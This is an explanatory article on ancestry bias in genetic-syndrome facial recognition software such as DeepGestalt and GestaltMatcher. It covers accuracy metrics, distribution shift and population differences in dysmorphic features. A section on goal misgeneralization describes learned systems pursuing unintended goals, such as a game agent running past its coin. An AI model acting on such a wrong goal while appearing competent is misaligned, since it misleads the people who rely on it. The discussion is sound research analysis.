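# Ancestry bias and distribution shift in facial recognition of genetic syndromes: a case of hidden specification failure

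## How software suggests a genetic diagnosis from a photograph

Facial phenotyping software takes a photograph of a patient's face and returns a ranked list of genetic syndromes the patient might have. A syndrome is a set of features that tend to occur together because they share a cause, in this case a change in the genes or chromosomes. The best-known program, Face2Gene, comes from the Boston company FDNA and has been free to health professionals since 2014, according to The Scientist's *AI App Identifies Rare Genetic Disorders from Photos of Patient Faces*. Researchers in Bonn lead work on another, GestaltMatcher. Doctors use the lists to help decide which conditions to consider and which genetic tests to order.

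They need the help because there are so many conditions. *GestaltMML*, a paper on combining photographs with clinical notes, reports at least 7,000 rare genetic diseases, which together affect more than 6% of people. More than a third of patients wait over five years for a diagnosis, according to Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Deep Facial Phenotyping for Ultra-rare Disorder Verification Using Model Ensembles*. The face can shorten the search, since around 30–40% of genetic disorders come with recognizable facial features, according to an estimate cited by Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*. But few doctors specialize in reading faces this way, and a clinician who has never seen a disorder will struggle to recognize it. A photograph costs almost nothing and can be taken with any phone.

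### What a geneticist looks for

Dysmorphism means facial features unusual enough, for a person's age, sex and population, to suggest a genetic condition. Geneticists identify some of these features by measuring the face and comparing the results with normative data, so whether a feature counts as unusual always depends on whose faces supplied the norm. In *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features*, Ciancia, Madeo and colleagues (2024) explain to pediatricians that the gap between the inner corners of the eyes usually equals the width of one eye, and that a wider gap is called hypertelorism. Ears are low-set if their tops fall below a line through those inner corners. Ciancia and colleagues add that a few odd features on their own should not raise suspicion, because some are harmless variants. Age also matters, because some syndromes show most clearly in early childhood and others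 in adulthood.

A syndrome's gestalt is the overall facial appearance that experienced clinicians associate with it. In Noonan syndrome, for example, it combines a tall forehead, arched eyebrows, wide-set eyes with drooping lids, and low-set ears that tilt backwards. Someone who has met many patients with the syndrome may recognize this combination before picking out the individual features.

A gestalt can still mislead, so geneticists look for molecular confirmation, meaning proof from a DNA or chromosome test. The software learns from diagnoses that doctors have already made, and many of these lack such proof. In *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, the journal paper on Face2Gene's neural network, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues list molecular confirmation for only 42% of the people in their training data and 66% of those in their clinical test. The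 other diagnoses presumably rested on clinical judgment, in which the face plays a large part. If doctors systematically misread some faces, their mistakes went into the training labels.

### DeepGestalt: a fixed list of syndromes

Face2Gene uses a neural network called DeepGestalt. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers in that chain, example by example, until the output fits the labels. Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) describe the whole procedure in *DeepGestalt*, an earlier preprint of the same work.

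The program first finds the face in the photograph, using a detector that the developers tuned on children with genetic syndromes. It then places 130 landmarks on the face, starting with a few coarse ones and then adding finer ones. It uses the landmarks to straighten the face, so that it does not mistake a tilted head for an unusual one. Next it cuts out several regions, including the eyes, nose, upper half, lower half and full face, shrinks each to 100 by 100 pixels and converts it to greyscale. Greyscale removes hue but keeps light and dark, so some trace of skin tone remains.

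Each region has its own network, but patient photographs were scarce. Face-recognition systems learn from half a million to 260 million photographs, and rare syndromes will never supply that many. Gurovich and colleagues therefore first trained the networks on a different task, identifying the person in each photograph in CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. To do this, a network must encode features that distinguish one face from another, such as the shape of the nose or the spacing of the eyes. Many of those features also vary with ancestry.

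The second round of training, called fine-tuning, turns the identity network into a syndrome network. The developers replaced the final layer, which had one output for each person, with a new one that had an output for each of 216 syndromes. They then continued training on photographs of diagnosed patients. It is hard to tell from the preprint how much identity information survives this step. Gurovich and colleagues show heatmaps from inside the network and comment that identity-related features disappear in the later layers, but the heatmaps come from a single patient's face.

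For a new photograph, each regional network produces a set of scores, one per syndrome, that add up to 1. DeepGestalt averages them. With *R* regions, and *p*ᵣ(*s*) for the score that region *r* gives to syndrome *s*:

score(*s*) = [*p*₁(*s*) + *p*₂(*s*) + … + *p*ᵣ(*s*) + … + *p*_R(*s*)] / *R*

The software ranks the syndromes by this average. Averaging improved the results in the developers' own test, where the true syndrome was among the first five suggestions for 60.4% of photographs with the eye network alone, 77.5% with the full-face network alone and 83.7% with all the regions combined. Face2Gene displays the top 30 syndromes, each with a bar showing the degree of similarity.

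DeepGestalt can only name a supported syndrome, meaning one it was trained to recognize. Its scores always add up to 1 across those syndromes, and it has no output for "none of these", so it also produces a ranked list for a photograph of a healthy child.

### GestaltMatcher: a search for similar faces

Most rare disorders have too few photographed patients to train on. *GestaltMatcher facilitates rare disease matching using facial phenotype descriptors* (2022) introduced a way around this, which removes DeepGestalt's last layer, the one that names syndromes, and uses the numbers from the layer before it. In the original version, these 320 numbers form a vector that gives the face's position in a 320-dimensional space. If training has gone well, patients with the same syndrome are close together in this space.

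GestaltMatcher then compares the new face with a gallery, a set of reference images of patients whose diagnosis is known. It measures how far apart two faces are by the cosine distance between their vectors *u* and *v*:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For example, in two dimensions instead of 320, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so the distance between them is 0.04.

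The program ranks syndromes by going through the gallery from the nearest image outward and listing each syndrome the first time it appears. In an example from Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues, nearest images with the diagnoses A, B, B, C, B give the ranking A, B, C. One diagnosed image is therefore enough to add a syndrome, with no new training. This is useful because many disorders have few patients. The version of the GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB, a shared research collection) that Hustinx and colleagues used in 2026 covers 710 disorders, and 361 of them have six patients or fewer, too few for the team to include in training.

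Accuracy is lower for disorders that were not part of the training. With the standard method, the right diagnosis came first in 19.4% of cases for these disorders, compared with 38.5% for those in the training. One likely reason is that a disorder with hundreds of gallery images has many chances for one of them to lie near a new face, while a disorder with two images has hardly any. The 2026 paper reduces the problem by also comparing the new face with the average position of each disorder, and by pooling photographs of the same patient where several exist. These changes raised the two figures to 23.8% and 48.8%. Hustinx and colleagues caution that averaging may not separate disorders, age groups or ancestries that the underlying network separates poorly.

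Since 2022, Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues have replaced the network with a newer design and tried larger sets of faces for the identity stage, up to 17 million images. Fine-tuning on patients improved results for the disorders in the training set but did not always help with other disorders. They therefore combined two fine-tuned networks with a third that had learned only to match identities, and ran each on four variants of the photograph (original or mirrored, in color or grey). This gives twelve vectors per face, and the program averages the twelve distances between two faces. A network trained only on face identity therefore still directly affects which patients the current GestaltMatcher rates as similar.

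In GestaltMatcher, the ancestry of the faces matters in both the training set and the gallery. Adding a patient to the gallery takes minutes, but changing the training set requires retraining the model.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The usual measure for both systems is top-k accuracy, the share of patients whose true diagnosis is among the first *k* suggestions. Medicine has older measures for diagnostic tests, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ from top-k accuracy. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 children, 50 of whom have syndrome X, and counts a child as flagged for X whenever the software lists X among its first ten suggestions.

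| | Child has X | Child does not have X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in the first ten | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| X not in the first ten | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of children with X whom the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of children without X whom it does not flag, here 760 of 950, or 80%.

A doctor who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the child has X. This probability is the positive predictive value, which here is 45 of 235, or 19%. About four in five alarms are false, even with a sensitivity of 90%, because there are far more children without X than with it. The negative predictive value, the share of children without an alarm who don't have X, is 760 of 765, or 99.3%. Both values depend on how common X is. In a specialist clinic where half the children had X, the same software would have a positive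 predictive value of 82%.

The likelihood ratio is the alarm rate among affected children divided by the alarm rate among the others, 90% / 20% = 4.5, and it does not depend on how common X is. Multiplying the odds before the test, 50 to 950 or 1 to 19, by this ratio gives odds of 4.5 to 19 after an alarm, which is again a probability of 19%. The ratio carries over from one clinic to another only if the software works equally well on the faces in both. If sensitivity fell to 60% in some population and false alarms rose to 40%, the ratio would be 1.5, and an alarm would be very weak evidence of X.

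Top-10 accuracy uses only the left-hand column. For the 50 children with X it is 45 of 50, or 90%, the same as the sensitivity. It would still be 90% with no false alarms instead of 190, or with all 950 possible ones, though specificity would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. A test set with many syndromes combines many such left-hand columns, so false alarms don't affect its top-10 accuracy either. DeepGestalt's best-known result, a top-10 accuracy of 91%, comes from a test in which every patient had one of the supported syndromes, so it can't show how the software handles a healthy child or a child whose disorder is not on the list. FDNA later added a separate tool to fill part of this gap, the D-Score, which estimates how likely a face is to be dysmorphic. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* reports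 that the D-Score was trained on children's photographs, half from patients with facial dysmorphism and half from unaffected children.

Gurovich and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity in a smaller experiment. They trained a version of DeepGestalt to separate Angelman syndrome from other syndromes and tested it on 25 photographs that 20 specialists had judged in an earlier study. The specialists had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 78%. The software identified 8 of the 10 patients with Angelman syndrome (a sensitivity of 80%) and wrongly flagged none of the other 15 (a specificity of 100%). But with only 15 such patients, a program that wrongly flags one in ten would still make no mistakes about a fifth of the time. All 15 also had some other syndrome, so the experiment doesn't show how often the software would flag a healthy face.

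Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, needs the most care to interpret. In a similar test on Cornelia de Lange syndrome, 65 specialists scored 75% and DeepGestalt scored 96.9%. But 23 of the 32 photographs showed the syndrome, so anyone who answered "Cornelia de Lange" every time would have scored 72%.

Top-k figures also shift with choices that have nothing to do with the quality of the software:

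- **Length of the list.** GestaltMatcher's web interface offers up to 100 suggestions and DeepGestalt 30. For a fair comparison, *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* counts only the first 30 from each.
- **Case mix**, meaning which syndromes, ages and severities make up the test sample. When Gurovich and colleagues shuffled the true diagnoses among their test patients at random, the "right" answer still landed in the top ten 17.8% of the time. Ten blind picks from 216 syndromes would manage under 5%. The gap probably arises because a few syndromes are frequent both among the patients and in the lists.
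- **Averaging.** DeepGestalt's figure counts every photograph equally, whereas the GestaltMatcher group averages within each disorder first and then across disorders. Imagine a test with 90 patients who share one syndrome, all of them recognized, and ten patients with ten other syndromes, all of them missed. Counted by patient, accuracy is 90%. Counted by disorder, it is 1 in 11, or 9%.

Each of these problems can distort a comparison between ancestry groups. Case mix does so most easily, because patients from one continent may have syndromes that are easier to recognize than those of patients from another.

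### What "ancestry" means in these studies

Ancestry refers to the populations a person descends from. Researchers could estimate it from DNA, but studies of this software usually rely on what patients or their doctors report, sorted by country or continent. This sorting can be loose. In the journal paper on DeepGestalt, Gurovich and colleagues list African, African American, Arab, Asian, Caucasian, Chinese and Hispanic under "Ethnicity", mixing continents, a country, a language group and an old racial term. A Chinese or Egyptian child could fit two of these categories. Ethnicity is "Not Reported" for 41% of the people in the training data and 65% of those in the clinical test.

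Even a careful ancestry label is a rough measure. "African" covers populations whose faces differ a good deal, and a person with parents from two continents doesn't fit a single category. The label also correlates with other factors, such as the camera, the clinic and the age at which children in a given country first see a geneticist. If accuracy differs between two groups, facial features that vary with ancestry are therefore only one possible cause.

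Several later studies found that software with a reported top-10 accuracy of 91% was less accurate for patients of non-European ancestry, a difference that the 91% figure did not show. Why did the fault go unnoticed, and which of the checks that clinical geneticists already apply to their tests would have exposed it before doctors began to rely on the software's suggestions?

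## How a model can meet its stated goal and still learn the wrong rule

The fault went unnoticed partly because the software was trained and judged on averages. Training adjusts a network to minimize its average error on the training photographs, and developers then report its average accuracy on other photographs from the same source. Both averages can look good even if the software fails most patients in a small group, because a small group has little effect on an average.

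### Whose errors count

Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the shares of the training photographs that come from each ancestry group, and let *E*₁(*f*), *E*₂(*f*) and so on be the error rates of a model *f* in those groups. With *G* groups, the average error is

*E*(*f*) = *w*₁*E*₁(*f*) + *w*₂*E*₂(*f*) + … + *w*_G *E*_G(*f*)

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) starts from a weighted average of error rates across groups and distinguishes a group's share of the training data from its share of the population. Unless developers intervene, each group's weight is its share of the training data, which for facial phenotyping software depends on which clinics uploaded photographs. If Berlin sends fifty times as many photographs as Lagos, its error rate gets fifty times the weight, even if nobody decided that a missed diagnosis in Lagos matters less.

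Take two rules that a network might learn. Rule S names the right syndrome for 90% of patients in group A and 80% in group B. Rule T is right for 92% in A and 40% in B. Most doctors would choose S, which gives up two percentage points in A to gain forty in B. But if *b* is B's share of the data, the average errors, in percent, are

S: 10(1 − *b*) + 20*b* = 10 + 10*b*

T: 8(1 − *b*) + 60*b* = 8 + 52*b*

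T has the lower average error whenever 42*b* is less than 2, which means whenever B supplies less than about 4.8% of the photographs.

Suppose B supplies 2% of the photographs. A test set of 500 from the same source would then show 490 patients from A and ten from B. Compared with S, rule T gets about ten more right in A and four fewer in B, a net gain of about six. Training that works perfectly will return T, and T will also score higher on the test. Scoring the B patients separately would show that T gets about four of the ten right. Ten patients give only a rough estimate, but that result would be hard to overlook next to 92% in group A.

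If both groups count equally, S wins instead, with an average error of 15% against 34% for T. Developers can also train a model to minimize the error in its worst group, which is 20% for S and 60% for T. Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report that this fails in large networks without further precautions, because a network that has memorized its training examples makes almost no training errors in any group. Its failures appear only on new cases, so training can't correct them. With measures against memorizing, such as stopping the training early, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Memorizing is a danger for rare syndromes because many have only a handful of photographed patients.

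People who never appear in the data, such as the healthy children missing from DeepGestalt's test, have a weight of zero.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The weights matter most when the patients in a clinic differ from those in the training set, which is called distribution shift. Developers' options depend on what has changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of shift, three of which are most relevant to faces.

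**The faces seen in the clinic may differ from those in the training data.** Castro and colleagues call this population shift, and the more general term is covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of faces, while *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each diagnosis *y* given the face *x*, stays the same. A program trained on toddlers and used on teenagers would be an example. So would one trained in Germany and used in Thailand, provided that a face that suggests Noonan syndrome in one country also suggests it in the other.

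Reweighting can partly correct this problem. It multiplies each training error by how common such a face is in the clinic, divided by how common it was in training. If group B makes up 2% of the training set and 20% of the clinic's patients, each photograph from B gets a weight of 10 and each from A about 0.8. The average errors become 12% for S and 18.4% for T, so S now has the lower error.

The drawback is that very few photographs now carry a fifth of the total weight, and one wrong diagnosis among them counts ten times. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common compromise, which raises the weights to a power below one. A power of one half would reduce a weight of 10 to about 3.2, which makes the result steadier but corrects less of the shift. According to *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights had a clear effect on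 deep networks early in training, but for most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 the effect had vanished by the end unless the experimenters added certain forms of regularization. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting could help small groups, though less than a training set with a better mix of groups.

Reweighting also cannot correct for a case that occurs in use but never in training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that such a case would need an infinite weight. With so few patients per disorder, many combinations of disorder and ancestry must have no training photographs, and only new photographs can fill those gaps.

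**The syndromes may occur in different proportions.** In this case, called prevalence shift, each syndrome looks the same as before, but some are more common and others rarer. This is the easiest shift to correct because the correction needs only the local frequencies, not new photographs. Suppose the software gives syndrome P a score of 0.6 and syndrome Q a score of 0.4, and that P made up 10% of the training patients and Q 5%. In the new clinic, P makes up 5% and Q 10%. Multiplying each score by the ratio of new to old frequency gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for P and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Q. After rescaling, these become 27% and 73%, so Q now ranks above P.

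This works only if the original scores were sound probabilities and nothing else has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs much as a change in disease frequency does. If the software suggested Noonan syndrome unusually often, a hospital could not tell from the suggestions alone whether it had more such patients or the software was misreading local faces.

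The same syndrome may look different in different populations, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. For example, a syndrome might give nearly all patients in one population noticeably wide-set eyes but only half of those in another. Or patients' eyes might be equally wide-set in both, but so many unaffected people in the second population share the feature that it doesn't stand out there. A network cannot learn either fact from reweighted European photographs. Castro and colleagues conclude that correcting manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the appearance changes. In practice, developers need photographs of diagnosed patients from the population concerned, and of unaffected people too if the software is to learn what is ordinary there.

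Even then, accuracy might not become equal across groups. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) notes that a disease that presents differently across groups may not be equally predictable in all of them. An accuracy gap alone therefore does not show that the algorithm is biased.

### When more photographs help, and when labels hurt

Collecting more patients from the neglected group doesn't always improve a model's accuracy for that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned networks on training sets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. In chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the training set included any. In photographs of skin lesions, a model trained without images from one source was almost 10% less accurate on that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor poor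 initial accuracy for that group reliably predicted whether increasing its share would help.

A better predictor was how far apart the network placed the two groups before fine-tuning. If it represents them nearly the same way, whatever it learns from one carries over to the other. Alloula and colleagues did not study faces. But facial phenotyping networks first learn to tell people apart, partly by features that vary with ancestry, so they probably separate ancestry groups well. If so, the ancestry mix of the patient photographs should matter a good deal.

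Separation, or how easily a model can tell the groups apart, also affects how much wrong diagnoses harm the model. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a quarter of the diseased cases in one group of medical images as healthy, to imitate doctors who miss the disease more often in that group. They measured separation by AUC, which here is the chance that a model, given one image from each group, scores them in the right order (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Accuracy did not fall significantly when the AUC was below 0.9, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. The mislabelled group did worse when the groups were easier to tell apart.

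Models have predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.94, and faces presumably reveal ancestry at least as clearly. So if doctors overlook a syndrome more often in African children, a network trained on their diagnoses may well learn to do the same, while its accuracy for Europeans hardly changes. Adding more photographs with the same faulty labels would not help.

### Four descriptions of the wrong rule

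Machine-learning researchers have several names for models that score well and then fail in use. The ideas overlap, but each suggests a different check.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training source. They retrained networks, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. Test accuracy stayed the same, but the models behaved differently on stress tests designed to resemble conditions of use. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which the model with the best average performance is the wrong one, so every training run goes wrong in the same way.

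Rules S and T can illustrate both structural conflict and underspecification. When 2% of the photographs come from group B, T has the better average accuracy, which is a structural conflict. But T's lead of six photographs in 500 is within ordinary chance variation, so luck may determine which rule a real training run produces. Developers could check this by training the software ten times and comparing its accuracy in group B across the runs. A wide spread would point to underspecification and would also mean that they could have a better model for group B without lowering average accuracy.

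A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the feature the model was meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Randomly splitting the pictures into training and test sets could not reveal this, because the positions were the same in both. The paper adds that larger datasets do not make shortcuts disappear.

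DeepGestalt crops each photograph to the face, which removes cues such as a clinic's wallpaper but not signs of ancestry. If almost all photographs of a syndrome came from one country, a network could do well by suggesting that syndrome for anyone who looks as if they come from there. This fault would differ from one caused by too little training data on a group, because it would produce a predictable error that researchers could look for.

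Hidden stratification occurs when a single label covers several distinct kinds of case and good results on the common kind conceal bad results on another. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. The drain is the treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and made up only a fifth of the cases.

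Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for such groups in three ways. Experts labelled the subgroups in advance, a radiologist looked through the errors for a pattern, and a program grouped similar images and compared their error rates. The program picked out the chest drains but failed to separate the relevant subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The simplest obstacle to using these methods on facial software is that ancestry often isn't recorded, as in DeepGestalt's clinical test.

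Two papers suggest that better records would not be enough. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the groups in which medical imaging models fail often do not match the categories developers have on file, yet most methods for protecting such groups assume that they are known. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a problem with finding groups automatically from the network's own features. Training encourages networks to discard differences that seem irrelevant to the task, so those differences cannot show up as clusters. A table of accuracy by continent could therefore still hide a failure in one African population, or in photographs from one cheap phone.

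Goal misgeneralization is the most demanding of the four ideas. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play a video game in which it earned points for reaching a coin. At first, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the experimenters moved it, the program still dodged every obstacle on its way to the end and often ran past the coin. It had kept its skill but was pursuing a different goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the example with S, 2% is not enough because S loses two points in group A, whereas a coin-seeking program loses nothing on ordinary levels.

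*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal if the situations that distinguish it from the right goal are rarer than the error that training tolerates. The paper proposes judging a model by its largest regret in any situation, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. If S and T are the only options, the largest regret is 2 points for S (in group A) and 40 for T (in group B), so S is the better choice however few patients group B contains. The method requires a trainer who can produce more of the distinguishing situations on demand, which is easy in a simulated maze, but a geneticist cannot generate patients with a rare disorder.

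Langosco and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate skill from goal in systems such as software that only ranks syndromes, which would make the idea of goal misgeneralization hard to apply to them. However, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to image classifiers, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if a ruler was in the picture. Under its definition, the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would bring that capability out, and its actual behavior must fit some other goal.

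GestaltMatcher may plausibly have learned the rule "find the patients who look most like this person". If a Thai child's nearest matches were Thai children with assorted syndromes, the software would be following that rule competently, whereas matches with no clear pattern would mean it was simply bad at analyzing Thai faces. The distinction matters when trying to improve the software. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that measures which usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. For example, a network with features that better distinguish individuals might group patients by family resemblance and ancestry even more tightly.

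### Missing data or a wrong specification?

Whether ancestry bias is a specification failure depends on what counts as the specification. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (what they build into the system), and the revealed objective (what the system ends up doing). They call a gap between the ideal and design objectives a specification problem, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur in the same system.

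On one view, this is an ordinary lack of data, or of robustness. The goal was to name the right syndrome, and apart from misdiagnoses, every training label rewarded doing so. None rewarded poor performance on African faces. Photographs of patients with rare disorders are scarce everywhere, and they were scarcer from some continents than from others (GMDB, for instance, has more patients of European ancestry than of any other). Shah and colleagues list more varied training data as one remedy for goal misgeneralization, not as a change to the specification. The term "specification failure" would also add nothing if it applied to every model that performs poorly on unfamiliar data.

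The opposing view is that the model's actual goal was to minimize average error on uploaded cases, not to "name the right syndrome". The developers then reported average accuracy on more of these cases. Both averages used weights that nobody had defended. Jones and Glocker argue that every way of measuring or reducing bias rests on causal and ethical assumptions, and keeping the default weights is also an assumption.

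The case for a specification failure is strongest for unaffected people. DeepGestalt has no output for "none of these", so training it on more patient photographs could not make it classify a healthy child correctly. The case is less clear for ancestry and depends on facts that experiments could settle.

One experiment would keep the photographs fixed and change only the weight given to each group in training, or the rule for choosing among finished models. If accuracy in the neglected group rose sharply without lowering accuracy much in the others, the data had been good enough and the problem was optimizing for the average. If nothing improved, that would support the view that the problem is a lack of data.

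Adding photographs from the neglected group gives the network new information and also increases the group's weight in the average. The gain in accuracy after retraining on Congolese children with Down syndrome could therefore have come from either change or both. To separate them, researchers could add the photographs but reduce the weight of each, so that the group's total weight stayed at, say, 2%. If accuracy for the group still improved, that would show the network had lacked information.

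Whether the goal was reasonable also depends on whom the company meant to serve. Average accuracy in the tested populations would be a reasonable goal for software offered only for those populations. But if the company offered the software to any clinic, that goal left out some of the intended patients, and the test could not have shown the omission.

More photographs or different weights might not close the gap either. Some syndromes may affect facial features less visibly in one population than in another, or produce features closer to those of healthy relatives and neighbors. Part of the lost accuracy would then come from the syndrome itself, and even a perfectly specified program with unlimited data would make more mistakes in that population.

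## How the same syndrome looks in different populations, and how doctors see it

Much of the evidence on whether a syndrome's appearance changes with ancestry comes from a series of papers by Paul Kruszka, a medical geneticist then at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, and colleagues around the world. Each paper covers one syndrome. Local doctors checked their patients for a list of known features and sent photographs, and the team measured the faces by computer.

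Kruszka and Tekendo-Ngongang (2023) review seven of these studies in *Application of facial analysis Technology in Clinical Genetics* and recall that patients were hard to find even with so many contributors. In *Cornelia de Lange syndrome in diverse populations* (2019), only 6% of the 246 participants, or about 15 people, had an African background.

### What doctors found on examination

Down syndrome is probably the genetic syndrome that doctors know best, yet its features vary between populations. *Down syndrome in diverse populations* (Kruszka, Porras and colleagues, 2017) studied 65 patients from 13 countries and found that five classic signs were significantly rarer in Africans: a short, broad skull, unusual ears, a curved little finger, a wide gap beside the big toe and loose skin at the neck. Most of these signs are hard to see in a frontal photograph. According to Kruszka and Tekendo-Ngongang,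 upslanting eyes and a flat profile were the only features present in more than half of the patients across the groups.

African patients also stood out in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, in which a missing piece of chromosome 22 can cause heart defects, cleft palate and learning problems. *22q11.2 deletion syndrome in diverse populations* (2017) covers 106 patients from 11 countries. Only learning problems and ear anomalies were equally common in all groups, according to *Consequences of 22q11.2 Microdeletion on the Genome, Individual and Population Levels*. When Kruszka's team left out the African patients, six more features no longer differed significantly between groups. *Ontogeny of the facial phenotypic variability in Mexican patients* cites other studies in which African and African American patients had only subtle facial signs, while Chinese and Chilean patients looked much like European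 ones.

Noonan syndrome seemed more uniform across populations. *Noonan syndrome in diverse populations* (Kruszka, Porras and colleagues, 2017) examined 125 patients from 20 countries and found that only 2 of 21 features differed significantly between groups. At least 80% of patients in every group had widely spaced eyes and low-set ears.

Other studies of Noonan syndrome report different results, even for patients from the same continent. Widely spaced eyes were present in 80% of Kruszka's African group, but Kruszka and Tekendo-Ngongang mention a small South African study that found them in only 25% of patients of African descent. *Objective differential diagnosis of Noonan and Williams–Beuren syndromes in diverse populations* (Porras, Summar and Linguraru, 2021) cites a Senegalese study that put the figure at 100%. Biology is unlikely to explain all of that range, since some of these samples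 are tiny and doctors may judge "widely spaced" differently.

The same doubt applies to Williams-Beuren syndrome, which results from the loss of a stretch of chromosome 7 and often involves heart disease and an unusually friendly manner. In *Williams-Beuren Syndrome in Diverse Populations*, Kruszka, Porras and colleagues (2018) report examinations of 105 Latin American, 24 Asian and 8 African patients. Over 90% of each group had puffiness around the eyes. But doctors recorded a starry pattern in the iris in 85% of Latin Americans, 12% of Asians and 14% of Africans. They recorded skin folds at the inner corners of the eyes in 73% of Latin Americans, 63% of Asians and 13% of Africans, which is one African child out of eight. Each country also had its own examiners, and Kruszka and colleagues acknowledge that much of the clinical data depends on their judgment. With groups this small, a difference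 can arise by chance, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that a feature is equally common everywhere.

### The baseline problem

Measurements avoid some of this subjectivity. For Williams-Beuren syndrome, the team compared photographs of 286 patients with photographs of 286 healthy people of the same age, sex and ancestry group. They used 44 landmarks on each face to calculate 126 features, which included distances, angles and measures of texture (the pattern of light and dark around a landmark). To correct for face size, they divided horizontal distances by the distance between the ears, and vertical distances by the distance from the eyes to the lower lip.

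The angle at the root of the nose, which is larger when the nose is short, separated patients from healthy people in every group. Other features were less consistent across groups. The table gives some of the averages, with healthy people first and patients second. A dash means the feature was not chosen for that group's classifier.

| | European ("Caucasian") | African | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
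| Angle at root of nose | 70°, 86° | 69°, 91° | 66°, 83° |
| Width of mouth | 0.394, 0.443 | – | 0.337, 0.397 |
| Thickness of upper lip | 0.059, 0.072 | 0.080, 0.098 | – |

A wide mouth is a typical sign of Williams-Beuren syndrome, and the Asian patients did have wider mouths than healthy Asians. But on average their mouths were only about as wide as those of healthy Europeans. Geneticists often express such a comparison as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a measurement differs from the average of a reference population:

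*z* = (measurement − reference average) / reference standard deviation

The average Asian patient's mouth scores (0.397 − 0.337) / 0.066 = 0.9 against the Asian reference but only (0.397 − 0.394) / 0.076 = 0.04 against the European one, so the clinical sign disappears when the European reference is used.

A doctor using European norms would make the opposite error with lips, finding the average healthy African's lips more suspicious than the average European patient's. On the European reference, the average *z* for upper lip thickness is 1.0 in healthy Africans but only 0.6 in European patients. These averages are rough, because they come from 28 African and 26 Asian patients and as many healthy people, and individuals vary a good deal.

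European norms are often the only ones available. In *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient*, Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues (2017) note that reference values for most measurable traits come largely from Europeans and do not exist for Africans, and that Africans rarely appear in the photographs that illustrate the standard vocabulary for minor anomalies. Yet thick lip borders and a broad nasal tip, which geneticists may count as anomalies, are common in Africans. A syndrome can also go unnoticed when its features are common in the local population. Kruszka and colleagues cite a report on three Cameroonian patients with Williams-Beuren syndrome whose features did not differ from those of many unaffected people in the region.

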